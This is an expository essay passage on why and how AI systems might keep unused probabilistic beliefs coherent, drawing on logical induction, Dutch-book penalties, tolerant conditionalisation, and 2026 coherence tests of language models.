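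The same rule keeps the market from becoming certain about open questions. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence drifted towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on as the price kept halving. The trader would never spend more than its dollar, but its shares would be worth more and more in the worlds where the sentence is true. The price must therefore stay above some positive level, even though nobody will ever redeem the shares.

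Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the method takes a formal theory's theorems for granted without explaining why anyone should trust that theory. The method also fails to connect a claim that something exists with claims about particular instances the way probability theory does. They propose replacing the share with a game that always ends.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable scheme of payments can approach the right value for every sentence once the sentences are complex enough. Their example is the claim that some column of an infinite checkerboard is entirely black. A natural scheme inspects larger and larger square corners of the board and pays if the corner has a black column. Suppose that column 1 is black only in its first square, column 2 only in its first two, and so on. The scheme then always pays, even though no column is entirely black, because the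 last column of each corner is black within that corner.

In their game, the owner of the share names a finite set of columns, and the seller then names a finite set of rows. The players look at the squares where these columns and rows meet, and the owner wins the dollar if at least one named column is black in every named row. If a column is entirely black and the owner can find it, the owner wins. The share's price therefore depends partly on whether anyone can find such a column, so it need not equal a trader's credence that one exists. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept this and connect it with constructivism, the view that proving something exists in mathematics requires a way to construct it.

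The game wouldn't settle a bet on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. It breaks a complex claim into basic facts, and the framework assumes that each of those facts eventually becomes known. Whether the number of grains is odd is already a basic fact, and nobody is going to find it out.

### Whether the reasoner has anything to lose

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the reasoner as something like a shopkeeper who adjusts prices to avoid losing money, though they call this picture incomplete. It fails in one of their own examples, where a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. The theorem prover then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, though it will never prove either one individually. In every remaining world the shares are worth at least $10, so the trader has gained at least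 $5 by the official valuation. But because nobody ever redeems the shares, a shopkeeper who cared only about cash would have made $5 and would gladly repeat the sale every day.

A reasoner motivated by outcomes would treat prices that are too low differently from prices that are too high. If a sentence can never be resolved, a reasoner that sells shares in it too cheaply keeps the money, while one that pays too much for them never gets its money back. A logical inductor has to avoid both errors.

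The budget rule that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe complicates this. A trader may make any trade that leaves it solvent in every propositionally consistent world, so it can back bets on sentences that do resolve with a dollar that is guaranteed but unpaid. A reasoner that honoured such credit could lose real money through its prices for unresolvable sentences. It would then have a motive to correct those prices, but only because somebody had obliged it to extend credit on those terms, and the warehouse system has no such obligation.

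The standard therefore seems to be the designers', not the reasoner's. The program simulates the traders and records their wealth. It sets coherent prices because of its designers' choices, not to keep that money. The designers wrote a rule for finding prices at which the simulated traders have almost nothing to gain, and they chose to value holdings across all consistent worlds.

The algorithm also takes no account of what the reasoner needs to know. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "not a decision-making algorithm" because it doesn't decide what is worth thinking about. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests a use in which the answer would affect a choice. FairBot, a program that plays cooperation games, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and either finds one within its computing budget or doesn't. A logical inductor could instead supply a degree of confidence that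 the opponent will cooperate while the search continues. An agent that has to choose whether to cooperate has an outcome-based motive to get that credence right, but the algorithm would give it no priority over a credence that has no bearing on the agent's choices.

Dragonevskiy applies a smaller version of the idea to language models. Simple traders look for guaranteed profits in a model's answers to logically related questions, and training penalises the model for any they find. Before training, traders could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by comparing answers to differently worded versions of the same question, or to a claim and its negation. Training reduced the profit available from negations by a factor of about a hundred, and the improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern not included in training. However, half of the runs ended with the model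 giving uninformative answers, which is an easy way to be coherent. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented this.

The penalty works whether or not the model has goals, and it can apply to questions with no known answer, such as whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

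## How an unused belief can later reach a choice

A defender of coherence can reply that no belief is certain to stay unused. The warehouse system may have no use for a credence today, but it can't foresee everything it will learn or be asked. The credence can come to affect a choice when the system draws an inference from it, takes in new evidence or answers a question. Some instrumentalists make the stronger claim that true beliefs are always useful.

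### Inference from either of two entries

Suppose the system has never delivered anything to a certain town, but has credence 0.6 that the town will hold its festival this summer (A) and credence 0.6 that it won't (not-A). Then a shop in the town becomes a customer, and the system learns that the shop will order a lorryload of tents (C) if and only if the festival takes place. Loading the tents tonight saves 10 hours of lorry time if the order comes and wastes 10 hours if it doesn't, so loading is worthwhile if the probability of C is above 0.5.

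The system can work out that probability from either entry:

- *From A.* The order comes exactly when A is true, so C gets 0.6. Loading has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 hours, and the system loads the tents.
- *From not-A.* The order fails to come exactly when not-A is true, so "no order" gets 0.6 and C gets 0.4. Loading has an expected loss of 2 hours, and the system leaves the tents on the shelf.

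As with the sand ticket offered for 0.50 hours, the choice depends on which entry the program looks up. But here the incoherence now also affects a proposition to which the system had not previously assigned a credence.

In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) describe a way to add a new credence without making an agent more incoherent. They measure incoherence by the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. This equals the largest sure loss that a bookmaker could inflict if no bet had stakes above 1. The festival credences have an incoherence of 0.2. Every coherent pair between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) is equally close to them, so the system can give C any credence from 0.4 to 0.6 without becoming more incoherent. A credence of 0.7 in C would raise the incoherence to 0.3. If the system followed both lines of reasoning and stored 0.6 for "order"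 and 0.6 for "no order", the incoherence would double to 0.4.

This rule stops the incoherence from growing, but it doesn't determine whether the system should load the tents, because it allows both 0.4 and 0.6. To decide, the system needs evidence about the festival or a further principle for choosing among the nearest coherent pairs.

### Updating from an incoherent start

An idle credence can also affect what an agent concludes from new evidence. A coherent agent that learns Y conditionalises, so its new credence in X is its old credence in "X and Y" divided by its old credence in Y. This rule is not defined for incoherent credences. De Bona and Staffel give an example with two agents, Jane and Clara, who start with the same four credences. Here a ferry and a shipment of lamps stand in for their letters:

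| Proposition | Credence |
|---|---|
| The ferry sails with the lamps aboard | 0.4 |
| The ferry sails without the lamps | 0.4 |
| The ferry sails | 0.9 |
| The ferry does not sail | 0.1 |

Suppose Jane and Clara have credence 0.4 that the ferry will sail with the lamps, 0.4 that it will sail without them, and 0.9 that it will sail. The first two credences should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.8. Jane and Clara then learn that the ferry has sailed. Dividing the first two credences by 0.9 would give them credence 4/9 that the lamps are aboard and 4/9 that they are not, which is still incoherent because the two should add up to 1. Dividing by 0.8 would give 1/2 for each. They may never have used their credence that the ferry would sail without the lamps, but it now bears on whether to send a van to the port.

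De Bona and Staffel propose to judge a plan for updating by the extra loss it makes possible. A plan to adopt a credence about the lamps after learning that the ferry has sailed works like a bet on the lamps that is called off if the ferry stays in port. A bookmaker can combine this bet with bets on the agent's other credences. Before they make any plans, Jane and Clara each face a sure loss of up to 0.1. Jane plans to move to 0.5, which adds nothing to her possible sure loss. One of the nearest coherent sets of credences is 0.45, 0.45, 0.9 and 0.1, and conditionalising from that set also gives 0.5. Clara plans to move to 0.3, which raises her possible sure loss to 0.23.

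The increase of 0.13 is Clara's "plan incoherence". An agent whose plan incoherence is zero satisfies what De Bona and Staffel call tolerant conditionalisation. A plan that achieves this always exists, because the agent can find a nearest coherent set of credences and conditionalise from there. If the agent is already coherent, this is ordinary conditionalisation.

As with the tents, the rule can leave the choice open. Any plan from 4/9 to 5/9 satisfies it here, so if sending the van is worthwhile at credences above 0.5, the rule permits both sending it and keeping it at home. If the credence that the ferry does not sail is 0.2 instead of 0.1, only a plan of exactly 0.5 has zero plan incoherence. That credence therefore helps determine the best update even once the ferry has sailed, when an agent might expect it to be irrelevant.

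The recommended update also depends on how one measures incoherence. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed a family of measures that compare the sure loss with the size of the bets. One can measure each bet by what the agent could lose, what the bookmaker could lose, or the sum of the two, and then limit either the largest bet or the total of all the bets. De Bona and Staffel limit the largest combined stake. If one instead limits the total of the agent's possible losses, an agent whose credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add to more than 1 should scale them down in proportion and then conditionalise. The festival credences would both become 0.5, and the agent would be indifferent between loading the tents and not loading them.

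De Bona and Staffel intend tolerant conditionalisation for agents that don't know where their incoherence came from, and they don't claim that rationality requires it. If a log showed that someone had typed 0.9 for the ferry instead of 0.8, Jane should correct that entry, whatever result the rule gives. De Bona and Staffel also note that people update incoherent credences all the time without becoming more and more incoherent. The philosopher Boris Babic examined what happens when incoherent agents apply a version of ordinary conditionalisation without rescaling. He drew a less favourable conclusion, arguing that the results count against advising people to approximate ideal credences.

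An agent that follows a tolerant plan has coherent credences after the update. It can therefore repair its incoherent credences when relevant evidence arrives, and it doesn't need to do so beforehand.

### Answering a question as a choice

A system that answers questions makes a choice when it states a probability. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how likely it is that the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. If the chatbot reports its credence, a credence of 0.6 leads it to say "60%" rather than "50%". A credence goes unused only if nobody ever asks about it and it never influences an answer to another question. A chatbot with millions of users has fewer unused credences than a warehouse planner with the same beliefs, but it still has a great many, since nobody will ever ask about most individual dunes or combinations of dunes.

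The system also chooses whether to give an answer at all. Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, built a memory for sales assistants that ends every query with one of four actions:

- It *answers* if one company fits the question and the memory holds a single value for it.
- It *updates* if the value has changed, giving the latest one and noting the one before.
- It *clarifies* if several companies fit, such as the fictitious Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems.
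- It *abstains* if its search finds no company that fits, or no current value.

These rules apply to stored facts, but a system could apply a similar rule to credences, such as answering only when its credence is above 0.9. It would then say the number of grains was odd if its credence in that were 0.99, but decline to answer if it were 0.5 or 0.6.

A system could keep its credences about sand unused by refusing every question about sand, just as it could refuse every bet. But a system that refuses too readily also refuses questions it should answer. Ahuja and colleagues tested nine systems on 310 questions, including 100 whose answers were not in the stored records. Ahuja and colleagues' own system declined to answer 91% of the unanswerable questions and about 3% of the others. Another system, Mem0, declined to answer 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 87% of the answerable ones.

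An answer can depend on a credence without affecting anything the system wants. If a visitor asks the warehouse system about the Sahara, answering "60%" rather than "50%" makes no difference to whether deliveries arrive on time. The credence now affects what the system says, but the system still has no outcome-based motive to repair it. It would have one if it wanted to give accurate answers or keep its users' trust. A user who asked about "odd" and then "even", and heard "60%" both times, would have good reason to doubt its other figures.

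### Repair on demand

These examples show that an agent can easily be wrong about which of its credences are idle, but not that it should repair them all now. The warehouse system can wait until the shop becomes a customer, then compare its two entries about the festival and make them coherent before it decides about the tents. The correction is one subtraction, and it takes no longer than it would have a year earlier.

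Let k be the cost of repairing a credence now, L the cost of leaving the repair until a choice depends on it, and r the probability that any choice ever will. L includes the later work and any losses from delay or mistakes. Repair in advance costs k, and repair on demand has an expected cost of rL. Repair in advance is therefore cheaper only if:

r > k / L

If late repair takes no more effort than early repair, k/L is at least 1 and waiting is never worse. If r, the chance of a future decision, is one in a thousand, early repair is worthwhile only if late repair would take more than a thousand times as much effort. So a small chance of a future decision gives the agent a motive to be ready to repair a credence, which is weaker than a motive to repair it now.

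Repair on demand works only if the agent notices the problem in time. A system that looked up A and never looked up not-A would load the tents without discovering any conflict. It could guard against this by comparing a credence with the credence in its negation the first time it used either. Checking a pair takes little computation, but some incoherence appears only when an agent examines many credences together, as the example of the three dunes showed.

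Ahuja and colleagues apply a similar policy to conflicting records. Their system keeps every record as it arrives, links similar names without merging them, and decides which company a question is about only when somebody asks it. On the 15 questions where the right response was to notice an ambiguity and ask for clarification, the system scored 80% and no rival scored above 40%. With so few questions, the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the design shows that a system can postpone resolving conflicts without losing the information it needs to resolve them.

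### When repair in advance is better

Waiting to repair incoherent credences until a choice depends on them is worse when the agent has little time to choose. *Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001) studies how a system should use its idle time on problems that might arrive later. *Investigations of Continual Computation* (Shahaf and Horvitz, 2009) extends this work to problems with strict deadlines. If the system can solve a problem between its arrival and its deadline, it doesn't need to work in advance. If a problem takes ten minutes and is due four minutes after it arrives, the system has to do six minutes of the work beforehand. With only five minutes done, it would still miss the deadline.

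By this standard, the festival credences need early attention only if the system won't have time to do a subtraction before deciding about the tents. A large set of connected credences might need early attention because checking it for coherence can take a long time.

Early work can also be wasted. Shahaf and Horvitz simulated a system that refreshed stored web pages before anyone requested them. Most of the time, it delivered 10% to 30% more value than a system that waited for requests, but at some points it did worse because it was preparing for future requests while current ones waited. They note that results can go stale before anyone uses them. If the system in the festival example repaired its credences in January and the town announced its plans in March, the announcement would replace the repaired credences.

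Experiments with language models suggest that preparation helps least with the questions that are hardest to predict. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematical problems into background information and a question, and let models reason about the background before they saw the question. The models then needed about a fifth as much computation at answer time to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that computation at answer time costs ten times as much as earlier computation. Accuracy improved more when the question was easier to predict from the background, and a warehouse's records would not help anyone predict a question about the Sahara.

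Early repair also helps because an agent may not be able to trace an error once it has combined the faulty credence with others. Suppose the warehouse system multiplies 0.6 by the thousand tents in the order, adds the resulting 600 to its expected orders from two hundred other towns, and stores only the total. If it later notices that its festival credences were incoherent, it can't tell how much of the total to change.

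A system can avoid this by recording where its figures came from. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) tested what happens when a memory system stores a wrong update and is later told that the update was wrong, but isn't given the earlier value again. A version that kept the earlier value and recorded what had replaced it recovered that value every time, while a version that deleted replaced values never did. An agent with good records can therefore safely postpone more of its repairs.

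Early repair also helps when an agent will base many later beliefs on a credence. The warehouse system might conclude from its entry for A that it should load the tents, then conclude from its entry for not-A that the lorry to the town has no work that week and send it for servicing, leaving nothing to carry the tents. Making the two entries coherent at the start takes one subtraction, but a late repair means finding and revising every plan that relied on either entry.

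Qin and Lu found a comparable effect with facts that change. They told a language model where a household object was, then revised the location one or more times, with reports about other objects in between. One memory system determined the current location as each report arrived. The other stored the reports, and the model had to work out the location when asked. After one revision, the model answered correctly every time with either system. After eight, it was still always right with the first system but was right 25% of the time with the second. With the second system, the model usually had the relevant reports but couldn't put them in order. When the researchers supplied them in order, its accuracy after eight revisions was 94%.

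Settling facts early can make answers less accurate. Qin and Lu found that, on ordinary conversations, answering only from facts settled as they arrived gave 53% accuracy, while going back to the stored conversation gave 69%. The model that wrote the memory often missed updates that people mentioned in passing. These experiments concern outdated facts rather than incoherent probabilities, but a system that repairs credences early could make similar mistakes.

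Companies already sell a form of repair in advance. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories between tasks to improve its later work. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it removes duplicates and outdated entries and writes a new, organised memory, keeping the original in case the clean-up makes a mistake. A process that goes through a whole memory may also correct entries that no later task will use, much as a rule for the warehouse system's whole table would correct its credences about sand.

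## Coherence as a by-product of how beliefs are produced

Coherence can also arise while a system is forming its beliefs, in which case the system needs no motive to repair them afterward. This could happen because the system computes every credence from one model, because it reasons about everything in the same careful way, or because its training rewards good predictions. Designers can also deliberately train a system to be coherent. Each of these mechanisms makes only some idle credences coherent.

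### One model behind every credence

Suppose a textile plant supplies the warehouse, and several sources have reported on whether the plant will close this year. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, calculates the probabilities in a case like this. One source, the Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open, but the Gazette may be careful or careless. Given all the reports, the probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless.

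These three numbers define a network with two variables. Multiplying them out gives a probability for each combination:

| | Plant closes | Plant stays open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazette careful | 0.029 | 0.229 | 0.258 |
| Gazette careless | 0.278 | 0.464 | 0.742 |
| Total | 0.307 | 0.693 | 1 |

The warehouse system uses the 0.307 to decide whether to stock up on cloth. None of its decisions depend on its credence that either the Gazette is careful or the plant will close. But if it calculates that credence, it adds three cells of the same table and gets 0.536, which is coherent with its other credences. The four cells can form sixteen propositions, including a tautology and a contradiction, and three stored numbers determine the credences in all of them.

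Coherence follows from the way the system reads the table. It adds up the cells in which a proposition is true to get its credence in that proposition. If A and B exclude each other, they share no cells, so the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B. All the cells add up to 1. The credences are coherent even if the numbers in the table are inaccurate. If someone had typed 0.734 instead of 0.374, the system would give 0.574 to the plant closing and 0.426 to its staying open, which is coherent but badly wrong.

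The simplest case is a table of two cells, as in the program that gets its credence in "even" by subtracting its credence in "odd" from 1.

This guarantee no longer holds when different credences come from different calculations. Suppose a faster program estimates the chance of closure directly from the headlines and returns 0.40, while the network gives 0.693 to the plant staying open. The two credences then add up to 1.093. Potash tested language models for this kind of mismatch by asking for the overall probability and each of its components in separate calls. Some models gave overall probabilities that were inconsistent with their components, although nearly all the mismatch disappeared in the simpler synthetic problems that stated every number.

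Approximation can have the same effect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that samples a few possible explanations because there are far too many to sum over exactly. Suppose the warehouse system similarly uses its network to draw 100 imaginary cases for each credence. The plant might close in 34 of the cases drawn for the first question and stay open in 71 of those drawn for the second, giving credences of 0.34 and 0.71. If the system had used the first 100 cases for both questions, it would have got 0.34 and 0.66. So even a rough approximation doesn't make credences incoherent if they all come from the same sample.

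A joint model also doesn't make credences coherent for propositions it leaves out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model an agent uses to predict its environment need not represent every aspect of it. A model built for a warehouse would probably have no variable for the number of grains of sand in the Sahara, and matters that guide no choice are the obvious ones to omit.

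### When careful reasoning costs less than sorting

Even without a joint model, a system might form all its credences carefully because it would take too long to find out which of them matter. Let k be the cost of reasoning carefully about one credence, s the cost of finding out whether that credence will ever guide a choice, and f the share of credences that will. For N credences, the two policies cost:

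- *Careful about everything:* Nk
- *Sort first, then careful where it matters:* N(s + fk)

Reasoning carefully about every credence takes less effort than first sorting out which ones matter when s > (1 − f)k, where s is the effort of sorting one credence, k is the effort of reasoning carefully about one, and f is the fraction that matter. If one credence in ten matters, sorting saves effort only when it takes less than nine tenths as much effort as careful reasoning.

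For the credences about sand, careful reasoning takes one subtraction, which is less work than forecasting every contract the warehouse might be offered to find out whether the credences matter. For the digit of pi, checking whether it matters is easier than reasoning carefully, because the computation is enormous and the system can see almost immediately that nobody is likely to ask. A general procedure that saves effort should therefore produce coherence between a proposition and its negation much more reliably than coherence that requires a long calculation.

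Mistakes in sorting strengthen the case for the general procedure. Suppose that sorting overlooks a share e of the credences that matter, and that each oversight costs L. The general procedure is then cheaper when:

s + fe(L − k) > (1 − f)k

With k = 1, s = 0.5 and f = 0.1, sorting is the better policy if it never goes wrong, since 0.5 is less than 0.9. But if sorting misclassifies one important credence in twenty as unimportant, and each such error causes a loss of 200, the left side rises to about 1.5, and reasoning carefully about everything is better.

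This gives the system an outcome-based motive to adopt the procedure, which saves effort and prevents losses elsewhere, but no motive to be coherent about sand. Similarly, a bookkeeper may check every invoice because picking out the suspicious ones would take longer, and still have no particular reason to check the one for paper clips. If an engineer offered to exempt the sand credences without adding any work, the warehouse system would save a subtraction by accepting. The sand credences therefore stay coherent only as long as exempting them would take more effort than it saves.

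The argument is weaker for credences the system already has. The system can wait until a choice depends on a credence and repair it then, so it doesn't have to work out in advance which credences matter. This is better than both policies unless late repair takes a lot of time or computation. The argument is stronger for how a system forms credences, because a system that was careless only about idle matters would need a second, careless method of reasoning and a way of deciding when to use it.

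Something similar may happen inside a trained network. Bengio and colleagues expect a predictor to compress its data best if it uses one representation for a claim wherever the claim appears, whether in a measurement, a translation or a report of what somebody said. Two representations with different credences would take up more room, so training would favor them only if they improved prediction enough to make up for it. They say designers should test this expectation, which concerns claims that appear in the data often enough to be worth compressing.

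### Training on prediction

Training can improve credences that the trained system never acts on. Suppose that engineers train a network on weather records from a city that the warehouse doesn't serve, where it rains on 30% of days. A common measure of error is the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. If the network always gives rain a probability of q, its average loss is:

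−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is (q − 0.3)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below 0.3 and positive when it is above. The loss is therefore lowest at 0.3, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.79 at 0.6. If a separate output of the network predicts "no rain", the same reasoning gives 0.7 for that output. The two outputs then add up to 1 because the frequencies of rain and no rain in a single set of records add up to 1, even though the engineers never required this of the outputs.

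The logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, like those an agent can build by averaging over the decisions it expects to face. But its weights come from the training data instead of those decisions, so the data determine how much rain in a distant city counts, even if no lorry ever goes there. The pressure towards coherence comes from the training and would be the same whatever goals the finished system had. Bengio and colleagues go further and forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the system's predictions.

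Some evidence suggests that beliefs can become more coherent without anyone aiming at coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a language model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The training reduced the guaranteed profits available from inconsistencies among the model's forecasts, although it didn't target consistency.

As a comparison for the no-arbitrage training described earlier, Dragonevskiy trained a small language model only to answer factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but the guaranteed profit available from bets on questions linked by transitivity, such as whether A is larger than B, whether B is larger than C, and whether A is larger than C, also rose, from about 0.004 to 0.020 per unit staked. Its answers to claims and their negations did not become more consistent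 either. A large improvement in accuracy therefore need not make a model more coherent, although perfect accuracy would make it fully coherent.

The training data may also lack the answer to a question. Nobody has counted the grains of sand in the Sahara, so no recorded answer can be used to penalise a network for giving a probability of 0.6 to both "odd" and "even". Its credences about the number of grains depend on how it generalises from other questions about odd and even numbers.

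Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor of text can give incoherent answers, using an example that applies well to the Sahara. Suppose two people write equally often about the desert, one always saying that the number of grains is odd and the other that it is even. The first writes 80% of their texts in a formal style and the rest in a casual one, while the second does the reverse. A predictor that has learned the texts perfectly will continue a formal passage with "odd" 80% of the time and a casual passage with "even" 80% of the time. If a user treats these figures as credences and asks about "odd" formally and "even" casually, the two answers add up to 1.6 instead of 1.

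Varying the answer with the style is sound as a prediction of text, because the style is evidence about who is writing, though not about the sand. More data and a larger network wouldn't help, because the training never compares answers to the same question across styles. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem by changing the data. They would record that a certain author said the number is odd, and treat the claim that it is odd as a separate statement with its own probability.

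### Training only on value

Some systems learn a model of the world that only has to predict what matters to their success. MuZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns to predict rewards, the value of a position and which moves are worth considering. Its training doesn't require the model to reproduce the board or the screen. Researchers call two models value equivalent if they lead to the same calculations of value for a given set of policies and value functions.

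A calculation of this kind multiplies the probability of each possible next state, s′, by its value and adds up the results:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here s is the present state and a is the action. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 10 whether the Sahara has an odd or an even number of grains. Moving probability from "on time and odd" to "on time and even" leaves the sum unchanged, so training on value does not favor one division over another. The model could merge the two states and have no credence about the sand. If it kept separate entries for "odd" and "even" that played no part in the calculation, they could be incoherent without increasing its training loss.

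Prediction training can cover matters that training on value leaves out. Training a network to predict the weather in a distant city penalizes bad forecasts of that weather, while training it only to predict the value of deliveries does not. Many systems combine the two kinds of training, so whether a particular idle credence is coherent may depend on which kind shaped it.

### What competent agents have to represent

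*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that can pursue many goals need an accurate model of their environment. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action has some probability of leading to each next state. A goal can consist of a sequence of up to n sub-goals. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

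The proof recovers the agent's model by offering it choices. Suppose a lorry has a 70% chance of arriving on time by the coast road. The agent must send it that way ten times, and commit itself in advance either to at most k arrivals on time or to more than k. A perfect agent picks "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. An observer who sees where it switches can infer that the chance is about 0.7. In general, the estimate differs from the true probability P by no more than:

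√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent handles sequences of 101 sub-goals at least half as well as possible, and the true probability of an outcome is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. The estimates are then fairly accurate but not necessarily coherent, because the bound alone would allow 0.6 for both an outcome and its opposite. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the error could be 0.02, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues note that agents may never need to learn about such rare events. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its next action doesn't need a model.

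The theorem applies to some credences that will never inform the agent's choices, because it assumes that the agent would do well at a wide range of goals, including goals that nobody will ever set it. For example, an agent trained to drive lorries on any road in the country has to represent the coast road well, even if its owners only ever use it inland.

Later results widen the theorem, but it still depends on the agent's goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their surroundings. An agent whose goals concern the true state of the world still has to know how that state changes, but one whose goals concern only what it observes can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. For example, an agent running a warehouse with goals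 of the second kind doesn't need to know whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains, because it will never observe this.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that an agent performs well on average over a set of tests, rather than on every goal. Such an agent must still make the predictions that separate success from failure on those tests, and when its information is incomplete, it needs a memory that works somewhat like a set of beliefs. But Nayebi adds that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

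Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, treat this unevenness as normal. An agent's success at shopping on a website may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting an order, and the agent can be completely wrong about parts of the site it never relies on. They therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. To certify a model of the sand this way, somebody would have to give the agent goals that depend on the sand.

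### Penalties for incoherence

Designers who want coherent credences about matters that no goal tests can build the requirement into training. Andrews proposes to penalise a model by the size of the best Dutch book against its credences. A computer finds the set of bets that guarantees a bookmaker the largest profit, with the stakes adding up to no more than 1:

L(p) = max over stakes b of [min over possible worlds of Σ bᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ)]

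Here pᵢ is the credence in proposition i, bᵢ is the stake on it, and tᵢ is 1 if the proposition is true in that world and 0 otherwise. When both sand credences are 0.6, the best plan is to bet half a unit against each proposition. One bet loses 0.2 and the other wins 0.3, so the penalty is 0.1 whether the number is odd or even.

The Dutch book theorem and its converse imply that the penalty is zero for coherent credences and positive for all others. Calculating it requires only the logical relations between the questions, not their correct answers, so it works for questions about the Sahara as well as any others. Andrews has not trained a model with it, and stresses that coherence is not enough. Designers would also have to apply the penalty to small groups of questions, because checking large sets of credences can take a very long time.

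Dragonevskiy's simulated traders impose much the same penalty. Of the runs that failed under this penalty alone, some settled on credences near 0.5 for everything, and others settled on extreme credences that were consistent with each other but no longer matched the truth. With an added penalty for inaccurate answers to questions with known answers, only one of ten runs deteriorated, and another narrowly missed Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. The typical inconsistency between credences in a claim and its negation fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after ordinary training. Accuracy on facts was about the same, at 85% compared with 83%.

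In further runs without the traders, the accuracy penalty alone reduced the violations between claims and negations to 0.118. It did not reduce disagreements between answers to the same question in different formats, which fell only when Dragonevskiy added the traders. One would expect this from the example of the two authors, since only the traders compare answers across formats. The method was less reliable on a model about five times as large, where accuracy fell to roughly chance in one of four runs.

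Some of the training statements were about invented things, so there was no truth to score them against and the accuracy penalty could not apply. The traders could still penalise a model that gave 0.6 to such a statement and 0.6 to its negation. These statements are more like the claims about sand than ordinary facts are, and a credence near 0.5 is an honest answer for both kinds of statement.

Bengio and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero propose Scientist AI, a system trained to give coherent probabilities. Its training objective, J, must be zero only when the system's answers are the probabilities that follow from a fixed starting distribution and the data. Those probabilities are coherent because they come from a single distribution, so any incoherent set of answers has a loss above zero. The requirement covers every question in a large family, whether or not anyone will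 use the answer. It also covers statements that no record confirms. When a record contains somebody's claim, the system has to assign a probability to the claim being true.

Bengio and colleagues state this as a requirement for a future design, and accept that a real predictor will never be exactly consistent. Their argument for the predictor's accuracy assumes only that errors become rare among the questions users are likely to ask. A question that almost nobody asks has almost no weight in the average error, so the predictor could remain incoherent about it however small that average became.

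In all three proposals, the designers want coherence, so for them it is not a by-product. The training can work even if the system does not share that aim or has no aims at all.

But no designer can include every question in training. Dragonevskiy found that the improvement extended to statements the model had not seen, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of corrected answers. If training includes no question about the Sahara, the system's credences about the sand there will be coherent only if what it learned from other questions carries over to them. Their coherence would still be a by-product, even though the designers had aimed at coherence in general.

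## What tests of language models show

Researchers can use language models to partly check whether coherence carries over to subjects that training never covered, because the models will give a probability for almost anything, including events that nobody can verify for years. In 2026 several groups measured how coherent those probabilities were.

### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about stocks' next-day returns. Each question listed a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, without naming the company. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. Combining these ranges gives 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Each model gave its probability for each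 event in a separate session, where it couldn't see its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar did this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date.

Andrews and Sarkar then looked for the most profitable Dutch book against each set of 14 answers, using a linear program, a standard method for making a sum as large as possible within fixed limits. The stakes could add up to no more than 1, as in the training penalty that Andrews had proposed. In one case GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. A bookmaker could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, sell a third of a ticket on the wide one, and gain (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock did.

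The guaranteed profit is also the smallest amount by which answers must be allowed to change for the whole set to become coherent. For the warehouse system's two credences about sand, it is 0.1, because both have to move from 0.6 to 0.5. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002067, or about a fifth of a percentage point. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.1994, about twice the figure for the sand credences.

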